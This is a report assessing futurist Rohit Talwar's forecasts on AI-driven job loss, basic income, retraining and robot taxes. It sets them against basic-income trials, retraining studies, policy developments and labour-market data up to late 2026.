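The American results also bear on transitional basic income. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of people gaining qualifications, although the estimates were generally larger for younger recipients. Recipients became more interested in running a business but were not measurably more likely to start one. Since unconditional cash did little to increase either activity, a government that wants people to retrain or set up firms has some reason to support those activities directly, as Talwar suggests.

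### What short trials leave open

The trials give Talwar partial support. Cash without conditions did not lead people to give up work in large numbers, and recipients in Finland and Germany felt better. But none of the trials shows what would happen in a society with few jobs. Recipients knew that the money would stop after two or three years, which is a good reason to stay in work. They were also a tiny minority in economies where most adults had jobs, so the trials could not show how a national UBI would change wages, prices or attitudes to work. And no one had to pay the higher taxes that a national scheme would probably need.

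A trial in rural Kenya removes the first of these limits for some recipients. According to Reinvantage's *The case for universal basic income is becoming harder to ignore* (2026), the charity GiveDirectly has been paying about 23,000 adults there since 2018 in an experiment planned to last 12 years. But foreign donors fund it, and it is doubtful that results from a poor farming region would apply to a rich country that has lost its office jobs.

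Cash may also fail to replace what people get from work besides pay. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by researchers who helped evaluate the German trial, considers basic income alongside job guarantees, under which the state offers work to anyone who needs it. Two of them, Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, studied such a scheme in Marienthal, an Austrian town known for research on mass unemployment in the 1930s. They found that long-term unemployed people who were offered a job gained income, social contact, status and a structure to their day. If Talwar's forecast came true, a basic income would provide the income but not necessarily the other benefits.

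### Whether retraining works

The nearest precedent for a transitional basic income is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Congress let it close to new applicants in 2022, about when Talwar wrote his column. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications were approved with those whose applications were denied. Some officials approved more applications than others, so luck partly decided who got help. Over ten years, the approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

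An official evaluation that the research firm Mathematica published in 2012 was less favourable. It compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were still earning less four years after losing their jobs, partly because they had spent much of that time in training. Hyman's method better separates the programme's effect from the characteristics of the people who used it, but both results suggest that governments should not expect quick savings.

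Training aimed at a specific employer or industry has done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that prepare low-paid workers for particular industries, and found that earnings rose by roughly 12 to 34%. These programmes screen applicants and give participants much individual support, so a government could not count on the same gains if it enrolled everyone who lost a job.

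The evidence most relevant to Talwar's view is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman and three colleagues. They used records of 1.6 million periods of publicly funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2023, and compared trainees with similar people who received only job-hunting help. Trainees whose old occupations were highly exposed to AI raised their earnings, but by about a quarter less than other trainees did. Those who aimed for jobs that use AI heavily gained less than those who chose more general training.

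This supports Talwar's case for reskilling while employers are still hiring. It gives little guidance on retraining after cuts of 70 to 90%, when far more trainees would be competing for the remaining jobs.

### Governments and basic income in 2026

Talwar wrote in 2022 that a growing number of governments were "at least evaluating the idea". In January 2026 Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that the country would have to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away". eWeek's *Universal Basic Income Could Help Cushion UK Workers From AI Job Losses* (2026) reports that he suggested "some sort of" UBI and a lifelong mechanism for retraining. This resembles Talwar's combination of income support and reskilling, but UBI was not official government policy.

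Most public schemes elsewhere cover selected groups. Reinvantage reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago and has about five million people, used its 2026 budget to make permanent a programme that pays 3,200 households $500 a month. Wales paid £1,600 a month to young people who had grown up in care. In late 2025 the Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter, which is a true universal basic income but far too small to replace a wage. Neither the Cook County nor the Welsh scheme requires recipients to retrain, so neither is the transitional model that Talwar expected to spread most widely.

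## His statements since ChatGPT and the evidence on jobs up to 2026

Talwar probably finished his column on 2042 a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made AI that can write familiar to the public. He had been warning about AI and jobs for seven years by then, but he seems to have said little in public about basic income since then.

### Talks and podcasts, 2023 to 2025

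Most of his engagements in these years were about travel, business and general foresight. ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Rohit Talwar*, a directory of episode descriptions, lists a conversation about Malaysian tourism in July 2023, another about diversity in the travel industry in February 2024, and two appearances on TNT Radio that spring and summer. In December 2023, as The Millennium Project announced, he joined an online panel with Alexandra Whittington, his co-author on the "end of jobs" article. None of these descriptions mentions basic income, but they are only a few lines long, so he may have discussed it.

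The most relevant podcast episode is from February 2025, on a show for people who work in internal communications. According to its notes, large corporations struggle to transform because of their size and conservatism, while small and medium-sized firms do more to prepare. The notes also include the line "No one cares more about your future than you do", which matches his insistence in 2022 that people take responsibility for their own learning. The notes summarise a conversation with three hosts, so some of the points may not be his.

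In June 2025 he held a day of talks in London with Jerome Glenn, the founder of the Millennium Project. The UK Node of the Millennium Project and Fast Future advertised three sessions on "different aspects of what could lie ahead" (*The Future of the Future*, 2025). The Millennium Project tagged its notice of the event "artificial general intelligence". Speakers Associates lists five talks he offers in 2026, on subjects such as leadership, global trends and financial services, and none on job loss or basic income. The list shows what an agency expects companies to pay for, so it is a poor guide to his views on welfare.

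### The Moscow Startup Summit

The fullest record of his recent thinking comes from the Moscow Startup Summit of 29 and 30 September 2026. Moscow's city government and Sber, Russia's largest bank, organised it to bring start-ups together with investors. Talwar spoke on the first day, in a session on five technology sectors in 2035.

The reports of his remarks all seem to go back to one press release. The Pskov news site Псковская Лента Новостей credits the Russian bank Sber in *Футуролог рассказал, как ИИ изменит бизнес, роботов, медицину, образование и космос*. PrimaMedia's *Код 2035* credits the bank's press service, and Gibson (2026), in *Futurist outlines an AI vision*, gives nearly the same text in English. If Talwar spoke in English, his words have been translated into Russian and back, so the quotations may not be exact. For instance, in the Russian text he says that China is obsessed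 with people not being left without something to do, where Gibson has "without work". The Russian version also describes Chinese builders printing three-bedroom houses for about 100,000 roubles (roughly $1,200), a price that is hard to believe and that Gibson omits.

Talwar expects people who use AI for their own tasks to keep getting faster, and small companies and creative industries to change especially quickly. He expects large corporations to change more slowly because of human factors, security concerns and fear of risk. He said their leaders don't mind staff using AI for reports and data analysis but hesitate to let AI agents run whole workflows and make decisions. They worry about who is responsible if something goes wrong, and managers wonder why anyone would need them if AI makes the decisions.

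Large companies are clearly not slow to start using AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 55% of large enterprises used some form of it in 2025, against about 17% of those with 10 to 49 employees. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and it counts a company of 5,000 people as a user if one department has a chatbot. Large companies may therefore still be slow to reorganise around AI, which is what Talwar was talking about.

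His remarks are compatible with the deep staff cuts he had thought possible by 2042. Small rivals with few employees could eventually force large companies to cut staff too. Job losses would then come late, and perhaps suddenly, once the large companies began to lose customers.

Talwar said that China combines AI with robotics in ways that keep people from becoming redundant, and gave its support for one-person companies as an example. Suzhou, Shanghai and other cities have offered founders of such companies cheap offices and computing power. This is close to his 2022 advice that governments should encourage people to start businesses. However, running a one-person company gives people work but does not guarantee them an income, and AI may compete with them too. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and found that after ChatGPT's release,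 people in the most affected occupations, such as copy-editing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than other freelancers. Those with a strong record of past work were also affected.

His view of teaching has changed the most. Talwar and Whittington had expected demand for teachers to grow, partly because nobody yet knew how to automate one-to-one support. He now expects every pupil to have a personal AI within three to eight years (between 2029 and 2034), patient enough to explain a differential equation 50 times. He said that in a class of 30, each child gets at most two minutes of the teacher's attention in an hour, while an AI can give a child its full attention. He still sees a role for human teachers, with AI helping them plan lessons and monitor progress, but it is unclear from the reports whether he thinks schools will need fewer of them.

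Extra attention from a chatbot does not always help pupils learn more. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary pupils different kinds of help with maths practice. Pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

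Talwar also described stages in the development of AI. He said today's systems write well and create images but cannot drive a car. He said the next stage will be AI that performs all human tasks in parallel and keeps improving itself, followed by superintelligence. His description of the present fits chatbots, but specialised AI systems already drive paying passengers around several American cities. His second stage is at least as advanced as the AGI he had thought feasible by 2042. Псковская Лента Новостей puts these stages under a heading about 2035, but quotes no date from him for any of them.

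None of the reports mentions basic income. This does not show that Talwar has dropped the idea, since the session was about technology sectors and Sber's press office chose what to publish.

### Free study for a share of lifetime income

In his Moscow remarks, Talwar made one proposal for helping adults through the change. He said most schools, universities and colleges use their premises less than a third of the time, so adults could study there. Everyone would learn for free and then pay a percentage of their income over their lifetime. He called this securitising education. Securitising turns future payments into an asset that investors can buy now, which could raise the money to run the courses. He argued that if one member of a class became a millionaire, the return would be huge, and much of it would pay for the next generation's education.

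As an invented example of how this might work, suppose 30 adults take a course that costs 10,000 each, and the class has 30 years to repay the 300,000 without interest, or 10,000 a year. If everyone earns 30,000 a year, a charge of 1.1% of income is enough, and each person pays about 333 a year. If instead 15 of them never work again, 14 earn 30,000 and one earns a million, their combined income is 1.42 million a year, and a charge of 0.7% is enough.

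This is an advantage over the retraining loan that Talwar suggested in 2022 in *How artificial intelligence will change our world*, because trainees who found no work could not repay a loan. Taking a share of income could still work during mass unemployment, provided that some former students became rich.

The millionaire in this example pays about 211,000 for a course that cost 10,000, so people who expect to do well would rather pay the fee in cash. If they can, the scheme keeps mostly people with poorer prospects and has to charge them more.

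Yale University had this problem with a scheme it started in 1971. Students owed 0.4% of their yearly income for each $1,000 they borrowed, until their whole group had cleared its debt or 35 years had passed. Some high earners bought themselves out and other borrowers stopped paying, which left the rest to repay the group's debt until Yale ended the scheme early. A government could avoid this by making the charge compulsory, but the charge would then be a graduate tax.

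Selling the contracts to investors also weakens a school's reason to care whether its students find work. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned BloomTech, a coding school that took a share of its graduates' pay, from consumer lending. The bureau found that BloomTech had advertised job placement rates of 71 to 86% when its internal figures were closer to 50%. BloomTech had also told students that it got paid only when they did, while selling many of the contracts to investors.

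Talwar's proposal, as reported, covers tuition but not living costs, so an adult with rent to pay would still need something like his transitional basic income while studying.

### Robot taxes and income schemes in 2026

If counted from 2018, "Constant Transition" would be in its second stage by 2026, with income schemes for displaced workers funded by robot taxes. No country appears to have this combination.

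The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund is the closest to such an income scheme. Since 2021 it has covered workers who lose their jobs because of automation or digitisation, normally when at least 200 jobs are lost. It helps pay for training, careers advice and allowances for jobseekers, but the money comes from the EU budget. In 2025 Ireland linked its unemployment benefit to previous pay, with a maximum of €450 a week for the first three months. This is a higher benefit, but people can claim it whatever the reason they lost their job, and social insurance pays for it.

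Robot taxes have made even less progress. The European Parliament rejected the idea in February 2017, eight months before Talwar's article. Several governments have since made it cheaper to automate. Since 2023, Britain has let companies deduct the full cost of most new machinery from their taxable profits in the year they buy it, and in 2025 the United States permanently restored a similar rule. Talwar, Wells and Whittington expected Singapore to be among the first countries with a robot tax, but its 2026 budget let firms deduct four times what they spend on AI, for up to S$50,000 of spending a year.

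The idea still has supporters, including US Senator Bernie Sanders, who called for a robot tax in October 2025. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, a collection of experts' views on AI and work, includes "taxing the machines" and UBI among the possible responses to a transformed labour market.

Talwar and his colleagues were right that no government would introduce a robot tax within two to five years of 2017. They also expected that such taxes could be common in industrial nations by 2030. That now looks very unlikely, because many countries would have to design, pass and start collecting them in little more than three years.

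It would be unfair to judge the scenario as strictly, because it was not a forecast. If its timeline starts with ChatGPT's release, "Constant Transition" would still be in its first stage in 2026. In that stage, governments react slowly and several of them try basic income, which describes 2026 reasonably well.

### What has happened to jobs

Talwar's largest forecasts of job loss extend years into the future, and the one he gave the headteachers in 2015 runs to 2045. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of people aged 15 to 64 with a job rose from about 66% in 2015 to about 70% in 2024. Some jobs may have disappeared and been replaced by others, but the figures show that mass unemployment had not begun by 2024.

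The clearest signs of change are among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is highly exposed if AI can do many of its tasks, as in software development.

The same economists had described this gap in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, in case young people in exposed jobs had worked for firms in trouble, and still found a gap of 13%. The number of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 6% since late 2022. The gap was larger than this because employment in other jobs had grown. Employment of older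 workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

In France, Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall sharply with little effect on headcount because recruits are a small part of any workforce. If a firm with 100 staff usually hires four young people a year and now hires two, it has halved its youth hiring but is only 2% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

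Canadian evidence suggests that AI may not explain all of this. Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Central banks were raising interest rates sharply in late 2022, and some companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would hurt newcomers first, since it is easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss staff. The American study's adjustment partly addresses this problem, but a firm under pressure might cut junior office jobs first even without AI.

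In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and they could rule out average effects of more than about 1%. Their records end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

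Company surveys and announcements give some much larger numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley found AI-related cuts were hitting Britain hardest, with net job losses of 8% over 12 months. The bank had surveyed companies with at least a year of AI use in five industries, so the figure does not describe the whole British economy. An 8% fall across the country would have removed about 2.7 million jobs, and no loss close to that size occurred. Fortune also mentions 30,000 corporate job cuts at Amazon since October 2025, which the company had earlier said were not about AI.

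### Which scenarios fit

These findings fit the early years of two of Talwar's scenarios. One would expect steady headcounts in "The New Boom", where firms lay off fewer people than feared. Weak hiring of young people could be the beginning of "Constant Transition", where many workers are displaced before new jobs appear. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether a 23-year-old whom nobody hires as a programmer soon finds equally good work elsewhere, which counts of jobs in particular occupations don't show. If she does, "The New Boom" is the better description.

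Forecasters disagree about this too. Куликова reports in *ВЭФ спрогнозировал исчезновение 128 млн рабочих мест к 2032 году* that the World Economic Forum expects the world to gain 217 million jobs and lose 128 million by 2032, a net gain of 89 million, and expects 64% of workers to need new skills. This forecast is close to "The New Boom", though it relies heavily on employers' stated plans. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is much more pessimistic and calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans", as Fortune reports. If he is right, AI may also be able to do the next job the 23-year-old trains for.

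The bleaker scenarios, "Government Takes Control" and "Wild Frontiers", both involve rapid layoffs, and the second also involves a collapse in tax revenue. Neither scenario had happened by late 2026, but the evidence does not rule out either one happening later, especially if large companies are holding back, as Talwar said in Moscow.

The figures on young people matter for his policies because a firm that stops recruiting makes nobody redundant. A tax on redundancies would raise nothing from such a firm, and a benefit for displaced workers would not help people who never got a first job. His corporation tax based on revenue or profit per employee could still apply to the firm, and a transitional basic income open to anyone in training would cover the people it did not hire.
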